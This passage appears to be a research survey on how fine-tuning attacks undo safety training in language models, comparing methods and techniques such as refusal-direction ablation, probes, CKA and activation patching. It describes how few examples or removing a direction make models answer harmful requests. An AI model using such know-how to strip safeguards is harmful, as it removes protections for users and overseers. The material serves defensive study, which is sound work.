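# Do Different Safety Training Methods Fail the Same Way Inside a Model Under Fine-Tuning?

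## Safety training, fine-tuning attacks and the question of a shared internal route

Developers use safety training to teach a language model to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, and companies and hobbyists routinely use it to adapt a model to their own tasks. A short round of fine-tuning can undo safety training, so that the model answers requests it used to refuse. This sometimes takes only a few dozen examples, and it can happen even when the examples are harmless. All the main methods of safety training have this weakness to some degree.

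Those methods change a model in quite different ways, so they might also fail in different ways. Fine-tuning might always restore the internal state the model had before safety training, or the stronger methods might fail through some other mechanism. No single study appears to have tested all the main methods with the same attacks and the same internal measurements, so an answer has to come from partial comparisons, often on different models.

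### One request, four checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, divide training into pretraining, instruction tuning and safety tuning. A fine-tuning attack adds a fourth step. They give the example of two requests, to design a bomb and to design a cycle. The word "design" is harmless in itself, and only its pairing with "bomb" makes the request dangerous.

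The pretrained model, also called the base model, has learned only to continue text. Given "Tell me how to design a bomb", it may produce an answer, or a second question, or the next line of an imagined forum thread. It may well have absorbed relevant facts, but it has no settled habit of answering. Instruction tuning supplies the habit, and the instruction-tuned model now treats the bomb as a task like the cycle. Safety training pulls the two requests apart: the safety-trained model explains the cycle and refuses the bomb. After a fine-tuning attack, the attacked model helps with both. (The word "attack" covers any further training that removes safe behaviour, whether or not somebody meant it to.)

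The attacked model outwardly resembles the pre-safety model, the checkpoint just before safety training. In this sequence, that checkpoint is the instruction-tuned model, not the base model. The two are easy to confuse because many developers publish only a base version and a finished chat version. Even the base version can be an impure baseline. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) noticed that some of Alibaba's pretrained Qwen models already refused some requests, which suggests that they had received some safety training. For a cleaner view, they used OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose checkpoints run from the base model through supervised tuning and preference training to reinforcement learning.

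### What each method pushes the model to do

Six families of safety training come up again and again:

- Supervised safety tuning pushes the model to reproduce a preferred response to each example prompt, which for a harmful prompt is a refusal.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) pushes the model towards answers that score well with a reward model, a second network fitted to people's judgements of which answers are better.
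- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model and pushes the preferred answer of a pair to become more likely, and the rejected one less likely, than they were before safety training.
- Representation rerouting (RR), the training behind "circuit breakers", pushes the model's internal activations on harmful content away from their original directions, so that a harmful answer falls apart while it is forming.
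- Unlearning pushes the model to lose the ability to produce chosen content, for instance by making the unwanted answers less likely.
- Tamper-resistance training pushes the model towards weights from which later harmful fine-tuning fails, often by simulating such fine-tuning along the way.

The first three methods act on the model's outputs. Rerouting acts directly on the activations, and tamper-resistance training changes how the weights respond to further training. Unlearning is harder to classify because it targets content, but its training signal often still comes from the output.

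### Layers, the residual stream and the refusal direction

To ask whether an attacked model has gone back to an earlier state, one needs a way of describing the state. Language models of this kind are transformers. They cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token through a stack of layers. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer computes two contributions and adds them to it. One comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other from a small network called an MLP, which works on one token at a time. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, for token *i* at layer *l*:

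$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. The representation of a request at a given layer is the vector *x* at that point. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwriting it, a signal from an early layer remains available to later ones unless something cancels it.

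In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) traced how Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, comes to refuse a harmful request. They paired harmful and harmless requests that differed by a word or two, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a pie. They then copied activations from the run on the harmful request into the run on the harmless one to see which copies made the model refuse. By about layer 14, information about the harmful words had moved from those words to the final tokens of the prompt, and later layers turned it into a refusal.

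Arditi and colleagues looked for a single quantity that controls this last step. They ran a chat model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the activations for each set. The difference between the averages is a candidate refusal direction:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}, \qquad \mu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t), \qquad \nu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

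They computed this at every layer and at each of the fixed tokens that follow a user's instruction in the chat format, then kept the one vector that best switched refusal on and off in a separate set of prompts. When they erased the component along that vector from all activations, models that had refused nearly every harmful request began to comply. Adding the vector made models refuse harmless requests. For example, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous.

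This intervention worked in 13 chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Some had learned safety by supervised tuning and others by preference optimisation, so at least these methods leave models with a similar internal mechanism for controlling refusal. That is suggestive, but it does not settle how fine-tuning breaks the models' safety training. An attacker with the right vector can manipulate this mechanism directly, whereas ordinary fine-tuning adjusts weights to fit examples and may never affect it.

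There is also some doubt about what the direction represents. In a safety-trained model, harmful prompts differ from harmless ones both because they are dangerous and because the model is about to refuse them. Subtracting averages mixes these two differences, and Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their vector might represent "harm" or "danger". In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by reading activations at two points. They found a distinct harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's instruction, while refusal shows up at the end of the full prompt. In a test described in their LessWrong post of the same title, they gave models a harmless instruction and asked whether it could cause harm. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction flipped the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing along the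 refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

Refusal may also involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same subtraction but computes a separate direction for each set of prompts that a model should not comply with. It uses steering to test whether a direction is relevant, but does not treat the result as proof that refusal depends on that direction. A change along one refusal direction therefore shows only part of what an attack did.

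### How little fine-tuning it takes

The best-known early demonstration is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid service and Llama-2-7b-Chat directly, then measured the share of 330 harmful test requests that drew an answer GPT-4 graded as maximally harmful. Training on ten harmful examples raised this rate from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama. Ten examples with no harmful content, which trained the models to adopt an obedient persona, raised it to as high as 87.3% and 72.1% respectively. Ordinary data also raised the rate, but by less. One pass through Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, raised it from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. A similar collection called Dolly had a somewhat weaker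 effect.

Qi and colleagues concluded that safety tuning makes "relatively surface-level changes" to a model, but they measured only outputs, and a deep change that was easy to reverse would have produced the same results. Newer models and purpose-built defences are still vulnerable. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made all 21 open-weight models in their main test (models whose weights anyone can download) produce harmful answers, including the defended versions. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that even TAR, a tamper-resistance method that held up better than the other defence tested, failed in 9% to 62% of cases, depending on the test set and on whether the attack edited the model directly or began the answer for it.

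### Five things that could be happening inside

The simplest hypothesis, *restoration*, is that the attack moves representations back to the values they had in the pre-safety model. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) offers some support. In its experiments, training a model in the direction opposite to its safety stage quickly sent it back towards the distribution of text it had learned in pretraining, a tendency the paper calls rebound. But this result concerns outputs, and two networks can produce similar text from quite different activations. It also describes a return towards the base model, which may differ from the pre-safety model.

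An attack that fully restored a model's pre-safety state would also have to undo more than refusal. Orgad and colleagues found that removing roughly 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's parameters, chosen because they help produce harmful answers, sharply reduced its ability to give such answers and had little effect on most other abilities. The weights for harmful answers were much less separate from other abilities in pretrained models. Across the OLMo-3 training stages, this separation was at first mostly a by-product of refusal, but from the DPO stage on it held even with refusal disabled. Orgad and colleagues cannot fully rule out that more training of any kind would produce the same separation. Still, an attack that returned a model to its pre-safety state should make these weights harder to separate from ordinary abilities again, while one that only disabled refusal would leave them separate.

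In a *bypass*, the model still represents the request as harmful, but this representation no longer controls its answer. Zhao and colleagues report that training models to accept harmful instructions had "minimal impact" on what they call the model's internal belief of harmfulness. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by trying to repair the damage. It fine-tuned models on 100 harmless examples until they often complied with harmful requests, then used ten safety examples to bring the success rate of those requests down to 0%. In one version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fixed text prefix cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without any change to the weights. In another version, the rate fell only from 85.7% to 34.9%. A fixed prefix contains no knowledge about safety, so much of what the model needed to refuse must have survived the fine-tuning.

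Bypass and restoration are hard to tell apart because the pre-safety model may also recognise harm. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, trained simple classifiers to sort harmful from harmless prompts using the models' activations. The score was the probability of ranking a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Safety-trained models scored 0.946 to 0.976, and their base models, which had no safety training, scored 0.907 to 0.944. We would therefore expect an attacked model to separate the two kinds of prompt even if the attack had fully restored its pre-safety state. Distinguishing restoration from bypass requires comparing the attacked model's activations with those of the pre-safety model.

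An attack could also build *a new internal computation* that neither earlier checkpoint had. The clearest case comes from an experiment in which Lee and colleagues attacked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but held the first 18 of its 32 layers fixed. The model's refusal rate on harmful requests still fell from over 90% to 1% or less. On a given prompt, the attacked model's activations in those 18 layers are identical to the safety-trained model's, so they cannot have reverted to their pre-safety values. The damage moved to later layers. After an unrestricted attack, copying in the safety-trained model's activations at about layer 15 restored much of the refusal; after the restricted attack, this happened at layer 27 or 28. The upper layers may have drifted towards their own pre-safety values, but the attack cannot have returned the whole network to its pre-safety state.

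In *broad damage*, refusal disappears along with many of the model's other abilities. When Hossain and colleagues selected attacks purely for harmfulness, Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model no longer refuses, but it may not be able to give much dangerous help either. Its activations will also differ from those of every earlier checkpoint for reasons that have little to do with safety.

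Finally, the model may be *learning from the attack data*. This matters most for unlearning, where an attack is meant to recover suppressed knowledge. If the attack examples contain the missing facts, a correct answer afterwards is no evidence that the facts were still stored. The results were also ambiguous when Orgad and colleagues removed the weights behind harmful answers and then fine-tuned on harmful examples. The ability largely returned, which suggests the knowledge had survived, but some of the answers copied only the format of harmful content and had no usable substance.

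### Mixtures, and what they mean for a defence

An attack can do more than one of these things, and the same starting model can fail in more than one way. Leong and colleagues compared two attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat, one that trained it on explicitly harmful examples and one that trained it to adopt an obedient persona. The two attacked models gave about equally harmful answers, but the explicit attack weakened the harmfulness signal in the upper layers, while the persona attack barely changed it.

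Results can look contradictory for the same reason. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a study of code-writing models, found that harmful fine-tuning cut the probability of opening with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07 and rotated harmfulness-related representations by 54 degrees on average. This seems to conflict with the "minimal impact" that Zhao and colleagues reported. But the two studies used different models and training data, and a direction can rotate a long way while harmful and harmless prompts stay separated. The code-model study also measured the angle from the safety-trained model, so it doesn't show whether the representations moved back towards those of the model before safety training.

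The best defence depends on which answer is right. If every method failed by restoration, a defence that blocked the return to the pre-safety state could in principle protect them all. Widespread bypass would favour monitors that read the surviving harmfulness signal and ignore the model's decision to answer, as Zhao and colleagues propose. If attacks can build new computations, guarding a fixed set of layers is unlikely to stop a determined attacker. Leong and colleagues concluded from their two attacks alone that defences would have to be varied.

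Some evidence suggests that the safety method matters as well as the attack. *HARC* (2026), which proposes a defence that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together, tested several defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B against the same fine-tuning attack. Its own method and plain supervised tuning both collapsed within about 160 harmful examples, while circuit breakers kept some resistance until about 400. Circuit breakers, which reroute harmful representations, may fail in a different way, or they may fail in the same way but take more fine-tuning to undo.

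## How to measure whether two models fail in the same way

Testing whether two models fail in the same way requires comparing their activations, because the number of harmful examples it takes to break each model doesn't show how it breaks. A circuit-breaker model that takes more examples to break than a supervised model could still end up in the same internal state, or in a quite different one. Every common method of comparing activations can suggest restoration where there was none, or miss restoration that did occur.

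### The recovery ratio

Restoration is a claim about three checkpoints, so a direct test needs all three. Give the pre-safety, safety-trained and attacked models the same harmful prompt, and read the activation at the same layer and token in each. Along a chosen direction *v*, the recovery ratio is

$$R_v = \frac{(h_{\text{safe}} - h_{\text{attacked}})\cdot v}{(h_{\text{safe}} - h_{\text{pre}})\cdot v}$$

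The denominator is the distance along *v* between the safety-trained and pre-safety activations. The numerator is how far along *v* the attack moved the activation back toward its pre-safety value. A ratio of 0 means the activation did not move back, and 1 means it returned fully. A negative ratio means the attack pushed the activation further from its pre-safety value.

Suppose an activation had only three numbers, and was (10, 2, 0) in the pre-safety model and (2, 0, 0) in the safety-trained model. Attack A changes the safety-trained model's activation to (9.6, 0.2, 0), and attack B changes it to (2, 0, 8).

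| Axis | Change from safety training | Recovery under A | Recovery under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 units | 7.6 / 8 = 95% | 0% |
| Second | 2 units | 0.2 / 2 = 10% | 0% |
| Third | none | undefined | undefined |

A would look like an almost complete restoration on the first axis alone and like a failure to restore on the second alone. B is the more serious problem. It moved the model 8 units, as far as safety training did on the first axis, but along an axis where safety training had not moved the model at all. The ratio for that axis is undefined because its denominator is zero, and a table of the other ratios would make B look as though it had done nothing.

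Measuring the distance to the pre-safety model reveals a difference that the ratio doesn't show. The safety-trained model starts 8.2 units from the pre-safety model. After the attack, A is 1.8 units from it, while B is 11.5 units away, further than before the attack. In real models, the ratio can also become very large when safety training barely moved the activation along *v*, so it is safer to average over many prompts before dividing. Studies of unlearned models have also used ratios of this kind.

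### An old direction or a new one

The refusal direction is the obvious choice for *v*, but one can estimate it in the safety-trained model and hold it fixed, or estimate it again after the attack. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, did both, using a small set of refusal directions instead of one. With the original set fixed, they measured how strongly harmful prompts still activated it. They then extracted a new set from each fine-tuned checkpoint and computed

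$$\mathrm{Drift}(B_0, B_t) = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\,\lVert B_0^{\top} B_t \rVert_*$$

Here *B*₀ holds the *k* old directions, *B*ₜ holds the *k* new ones, and the starred bars denote the sum of the singular values of their overlap matrix. Drift is 0 when the two sets span the same space and 1 when every old direction is orthogonal to every new one.

Over 1,000 steps of standard fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, activation along the original refusal directions fell to 0.68 of its starting strength. Drift rose from 0 to 0.31, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 7% to 41%. Asif and Amiri infer that fine-tuning both moves the refusal directions and weakens the model's use of them. That may be right, but any quantity that changes steadily during training will track the success rate over the same run. Neither measurement includes a comparison with the model before safety training,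 so the weaker activation could be the start of a return to that earlier state or a move to a new one.

Re-estimating the direction also adds noise, since subtracting one average from another always produces a vector, whether or not that vector controls refusal. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) re-estimated the direction during instruction tuning of three models and found that it drifted in all of them, mostly early in training. But when *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) tried to update the direction during training, the result was very unstable, and it was hard to keep a vector that both triggered refusal when added and prevented it when removed. Some of the measured drift may therefore be estimation error, which one could gauge by splitting the prompts in half and estimating the direction from each half at the same checkpoint.

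*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds a causal check, which removes each checkpoint's own re-estimated direction and records the proportional fall in the refusal rate. A large fall means the re-estimated direction still controls refusal. The check works best on partly damaged models, because a model that refuses only 2% of harmful requests has hardly any refusal left to remove.

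### Linear probes and CKA

The classifiers that Lee and colleagues used to sort harmful from harmless prompts are linear probes. They also trained probes on safety-trained models and applied them unchanged after an attack with 100 harmful examples. Across six models, the ranking score was still 0.750 to 0.995, where 0.5 is chance. The attacked models therefore still represented the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts in roughly the same place as before, but the base models' high scores showed that this distinction does not depend on safety training.

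There are two more reasons to be cautious about the probe results. First, a classifier given only which words the prompts contained scored 0.834 to 0.846, so vocabulary alone could account for much of what the probes picked up. Second, a ranking score doesn't detect shifts. If an attack moves every prompt the same distance along the probe's axis, their order stays the same, even though all of them may now fall on one side of the original cut-off. This happened often. With the original cut-off, the probes classified at most 60% of prompts correctly in 49 of 72 tests. A test for restoration needs to measure this kind of shift.

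Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole sets of activations. Run the same prompts through two models, put the activations in matrices *X* and *Y* with one row per prompt, and subtract each column's average. The linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where the bars marked *F* denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. A score of 1 means that the prompts form the same pattern in both models, apart from rotation and uniform rescaling. If an attack restores the pre-safety state, the attacked model should score closer to the pre-safety model than the safety-trained model did.

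CKA discards much of the information that matters for refusal. Suppose attack B shifts the activations for every harmful prompt by the same 8 units on the third axis. CKA subtracts the average activations, which removes the shift, so its value between the safety-trained and attacked models on those prompts is exactly 1. Including harmless prompts that did not shift would reveal the change, but features that vary a lot between prompts, such as topic, can still outweigh a single direction that decides whether the model refuses. High CKA between an attacked model and its pre-safety version is therefore weak evidence that the attack restored that version, especially since both descend from the same weights and may have been similar all along.

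### Activation patching and repair

Probes and CKA only describe activations, whereas patching changes them. Lee and colleagues ran the safety-trained and attacked models on identical text and, at every generated token, replaced the attacked model's entire activation at one layer with the safety-trained model's. As a control, they patched in activations from an unrelated harmless prompt, which restored almost no refusal.

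Patching the last layer hands over the safety-trained model's answer, so some layer is bound to restore refusal in this test, and the useful measure is how early that happens. Lee and colleagues took the shallowest measured layer at which refusal reached half of what patching the last layer achieved. From that depth, the attacked model's remaining layers can still produce a refusal, but an attack does not have to go through it. When they attacked Llama with its lower layers frozen, refusal still fell to near zero, and the same test on five other models gave the same result.

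Their patches came from the safety-trained model, so they tested whether refusal could be recovered. A test of whether an attack restored the model's pre-safety state would instead use activations from the pre-safety model. If the attack did restore that state, these patches should barely change the attacked model's answers.

Repair tests ask whether putting the old refusal direction back is enough. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, did this by editing the weights. In the simplest version, a weight matrix *W* becomes

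$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^{\top} W$$

where *r* is the refusal direction and α sets the strength. An output *h* of that matrix then becomes *h* + α(*r*·*h*)*r*. The edit amplifies whatever the model already writes along *r*, and if the model writes nothing there, it does nothing. Success therefore suggests that some of the old signal survived and that later layers still respond to it.

Chhabra and colleagues tried this on a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on medical text. Before the repair, an automated search for prompt suffixes that defeat refusal succeeded 31% of the time. Amplifying the original direction at the layer where the refusal direction now appeared cut this to 4%. Amplifying the re-estimated direction at the same layer cut it only to 25%, and amplifying the original direction at its original layer cut it to 20%. They conclude that the original direction still applies, even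 though the layer that carries refusal may have moved.

Before any edit, the medical model already refused all 100 plain harmful requests in the test, so the edit mainly made it harder to jailbreak, which is a narrower result than "repair" suggests. Using the difference between the new and old directions also cut the suffix attack's success rate to 4%, though the model then answered 3% of the plain requests. Harmful fine-tuning may leave less of the old signal to amplify, so repair results could vary with the type of attack.

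Retraining is a looser repair test. Zhang (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, reports that a single safety example fully restored alignment in five models, however many harmful examples the attack used. Such a quick recovery suggests that the attacked models had kept most of what they needed to behave safely. The natural control is to apply the same repair to the model as it was before safety training. If one example, or one restored direction, makes that model refuse too, the repair works without any surviving safety training.

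### Controls for a fair comparison

Each safety method needs its own pre-safety checkpoint as a reference. If researchers use the base model instead, they count everything the model learned from instruction tuning as part of its safety training.

The attacked models should also be equally harmful when their activations are compared. Using the same number of attack examples does not ensure this, because *HARC*'s test models collapsed at very different points. Matching refusal rates does not ensure it either. Lee and colleagues found that refusal and harmfulness scores conflicted on about a tenth of answers, mostly because an answer was safe but contained no recognisable refusal. In OLMo-2-13B, an ordinary attack and one restricted to the upper layers both left refusal at 2% or less, but 89–95% of answers were unsafe after the ordinary attack, compared with 23–63% after the restricted one.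 If harmfulness differs this much, any internal difference may only mean that one attack has gone further.

Any comparison should also test the models' knowledge or reasoning before and after the attack, to rule out broad damage like that in Hossain and colleagues' Qwen3-8B.

Finally, fine-tuning changes activations whatever the data. A harmless run from the same checkpoint, with the same number of steps and learning rate, shows how much change to expect anyway. Changes that also appear in the harmless run are unlikely to have caused the loss of refusal, but only if that run left refusal intact. Even training on ordinary maths problems can weaken refusal somewhat. When Asif and Amiri trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on such problems, harmful requests succeeded 34–39% of the time, compared with 69–75% after training on ten harmful examples.

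### Does safety have a subspace of its own?

Safety methods would be much easier to compare if safety training changed its own distinct set of directions, or subspace, because one could then measure how much of that change each attack reversed. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such a subspace in five models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and Qwen-2.5 at 1.5B, 3B and 7B.

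They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned chat version and extracted the main directions of the difference. Then they fine-tuned the chat models on either 20,000 maths problems or 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs. The share of the weight update that lay in these directions was about the same for both datasets, and no larger than the share in random directions. This suggests the directions are not specific to safety, because if they were, the harmful updates should have been concentrated in them.

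Ponkshe and colleagues next kept only the part of each update that lay in the main directions. This preserved more of the update's effect than keeping random directions did, for both maths and harmful fine-tuning. In Llama 3.2 1B, the full harmful update raised a harmfulness score from 2.80 to 4.07 on a scale of 1 to 5. Keeping only the top half of the directions raised it to 3.51, and keeping random directions raised it to about 3.35. Maths accuracy rose from 13% to 36% with the full maths update, to 25% with the top half, and to 22–23% with random directions. They concluded that the main directions are directions of general learning.

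They also compared updates directly. For two sets of main directions, *Q*ᵥ and *Q*_w, containing *k*ᵥ and *k*_w directions, the overlap is

$$\mathrm{MSO} = \frac{\lVert Q_V^{\top}Q_W\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_V,k_W)}$$

which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 when one set contains the other. Harmful fine-tuning and safety alignment push behaviour in opposite directions, so one might expect their updates to overlap most. In fact harmful updates overlapped more with maths updates. The pattern also held in a Llama 3.2 1B model whose safety training used only DPO. Activations gave a similar picture: two sets of harmful prompts did not always overlap more with each other than with maths prompts.

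The evidence against a clean, removable safety subspace in the weights is strong but has some gaps. The difference between a base model and its chat version includes instruction tuning, so we should expect it to involve general learning. To avoid this problem, Ponkshe and colleagues trained base models only on safe answers, but the resulting models were hardly safe. Their version of Llama 2 7B scored 3.54 for harmfulness, compared with 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for the official chat model.

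The results for Llama 2 7B also fit the conclusion less well than those for the smallest model. In Llama 2 7B, the top half of the alignment directions reproduced about 52% of the rise in harmfulness, while random directions reproduced only 21–25%. For maths, the two were nearly equal. In this model, at least, the alignment directions seem to matter more for harm than for maths.

A probe can still work when subspaces overlap. For example, the points (2, 0, 0) and (10, 0, 0) lie on the same axis, so their subspaces overlap completely, but a cut-off at 6 on the first coordinate separates them.

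Similar weight changes are therefore poor evidence that attacks share a single route. The changes from two attacks may overlap because both involve learning, and those from a harmless run may overlap with them just as much. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) argues for a common route, in which fine-tuning moves models back along a persistent direction set early in training. Ponkshe and colleagues' results do not rule this out, since such a direction need not be specific to safety. They also do not rule out restoration in activations, because quite different weight changes can produce the same activations.

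### Refusal cones

Work on refusal within a single model has found more structure. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of subtracting averages. They wanted vectors that increase refusal when added and that, when removed, make the model answer harmful requests without changing its harmless answers. In the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families they found whole cones of such vectors, with up to five dimensions:

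$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\}\setminus\{0\}$$

Each *b* is a basis direction, and any mixture of these directions with non-negative weights should also control refusal. In practice, the mixtures did so less reliably as the number of dimensions grew, especially in smaller models.

The cones show that a few directions can control refusal with limited side effects. Removing an optimised direction from Gemma 2 2B lowered its score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, from 55.8 to 51.4, while removing the usual averaged direction lowered it to 47.8. Removing the optimised direction still had a side effect, which fits Ponkshe and colleagues' view that safety is entangled with other abilities.

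Ponkshe and colleagues accept that such directions can control refusal in a given model, but they dispute the stronger claim that the directions are specific to safety and remain unchanged under fine-tuning. The cone experiments did not include fine-tuning, so they cannot show whether the cones survive it. The drift that Asif and Amiri measured suggests that the cones move.

The cones also complicate the recovery ratio, because refusal may depend on several mechanisms at once. The angles between directions aren't enough to tell these mechanisms apart. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction could weaken another at right angles to it, because later layers mixed the two. They then searched for directions that could each be removed without changing the strength of the others at any layer, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions made more harmful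 requests succeed, and removing four was more effective than removing the single averaged direction. An attack that disabled only some of these mechanisms could look like attack A, with high recovery along one refusal direction and very little along another.

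## Refusal trained by supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO

Supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO are the safety methods most likely to share a weakness, because all three target only a model's outputs. Experiments on small models suggest that supervised fine-tuning and DPO leave earlier abilities in place and add something that stops the model from using them. However, that addition can take different forms, and few experiments have tracked what happens to it during a fine-tuning attack. There is hardly any evidence on RLHF.

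### The three objectives

Suppose each training example has a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. For a harmful request, the preferred answer is a refusal. If $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ answers $x$ with $y$, supervised tuning minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\big]$$

This loss does not include the rejected answer, which becomes less likely only because the probabilities of all answers must add up to 1.

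RLHF starts by fitting a reward model $r$ to pairs of answers. The loss for each pair is $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, so the reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher. The language model then writes its own answers, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

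The KL term penalises the model for moving its answer probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the checkpoint where this stage began, and β sets the size of the penalty. The classic algorithm for this step is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In theory, the best solution is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Ideal RLHF therefore only rescales the reference model's probabilities. A harmful answer that was possible before is still possible afterwards, just less likely. DPO starts from the same formula. Solving it for $r$ and substituting the result into the reward model's loss removes the need for a reward model:

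$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. If training makes the refusal four times as likely as in the reference model and the harmful answer a tenth as likely, the gap is 3.69. If it makes the refusal half as likely and the harmful answer a hundredth as likely, the gap is 3.91, which is a better score even though the refusal has become rarer. DPO can therefore work mainly by suppressing a bad answer, which supervised tuning can't do because it only promotes good ones. This difference might show up inside the model.

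### A thin wrapper over old abilities

The case for a shared mechanism begins with research on tasks unrelated to refusal. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied whether fine-tuning deletes an ability or only hides it. In one experiment, they trained a small transformer to count letters in a string, with far more practice on *a* than on *b*, then fine-tuned it to count only *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, *b* appeared exactly once more than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding one.

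After fine-tuning at a low learning rate on data with this shortcut, the model could no longer report the number of *a*'s, but a linear probe could still read that number from its intermediate layers. Deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the old ability and made the model worse at its new task. Jain and colleagues used the term "wrapper" for the computation that fine-tuning seemed to have added.

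They also tried to revive the model's old ability to count *a* by training on it again, which they call reverse fine-tuning. A model that had seen many *b*'s in pretraining relearned the task within 100 to 1,000 steps, while one that had seen few took about 3,000. A comparison model that had started out counting *b* needed about 4,500 steps and learned to count *a* only with a higher learning rate.

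A second test used language models that write short children's stories. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. Some models still put twists in 31–69% of their stories before retraining, so the fairest comparison uses the two that had fallen to 12%. A control model, which had seen no twists in pretraining, also started at 12%. After 30 steps, the two models wrote twists in 56% and 44% of their stories, and the control in 31%. After 300 steps, the figures were 69% and 81%, against 44% for the control. The control caught up by 3,000 steps, reaching 81%. Only a fast recovery is therefore a sign that an ability survived, because a slow one may be new learning.

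If refusal is a wrapper around the model's original computation, a fine-tuning attack could remove it and restore the pre-safety model, or it could add a second wrapper that cancels the first. The outputs would look the same. Deleting neurons can remove a wrapper cleanly, but this doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning removes it in the same way. Fine-tuning also didn't always produce a wrapper. In one set of models, a higher learning rate and data without the shortcut changed the original computation itself.

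### Supervised tuning, DPO and unlearning in one small model

The 2024 study by Jain and colleagues applied this approach to safety training, using a transformer with about three million parameters and an artificial grammar. Each input combined task tokens, which stood for words like "design", with text tokens, which stood for words like "bomb" or "cycle". When the combination was unsafe, the model had to learn to output a null token, which represented a refusal.

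From one instruction-tuned starting point, Jain and colleagues trained versions with supervised tuning, DPO and an unlearning loss. (The unlearning loss was the supervised loss minus a small multiple of the same loss on the forbidden answer; dedicated unlearning methods are more elaborate.) They then looked at how training had changed the first weight matrix in each MLP:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{safe}} - W_{\text{pre}}$$

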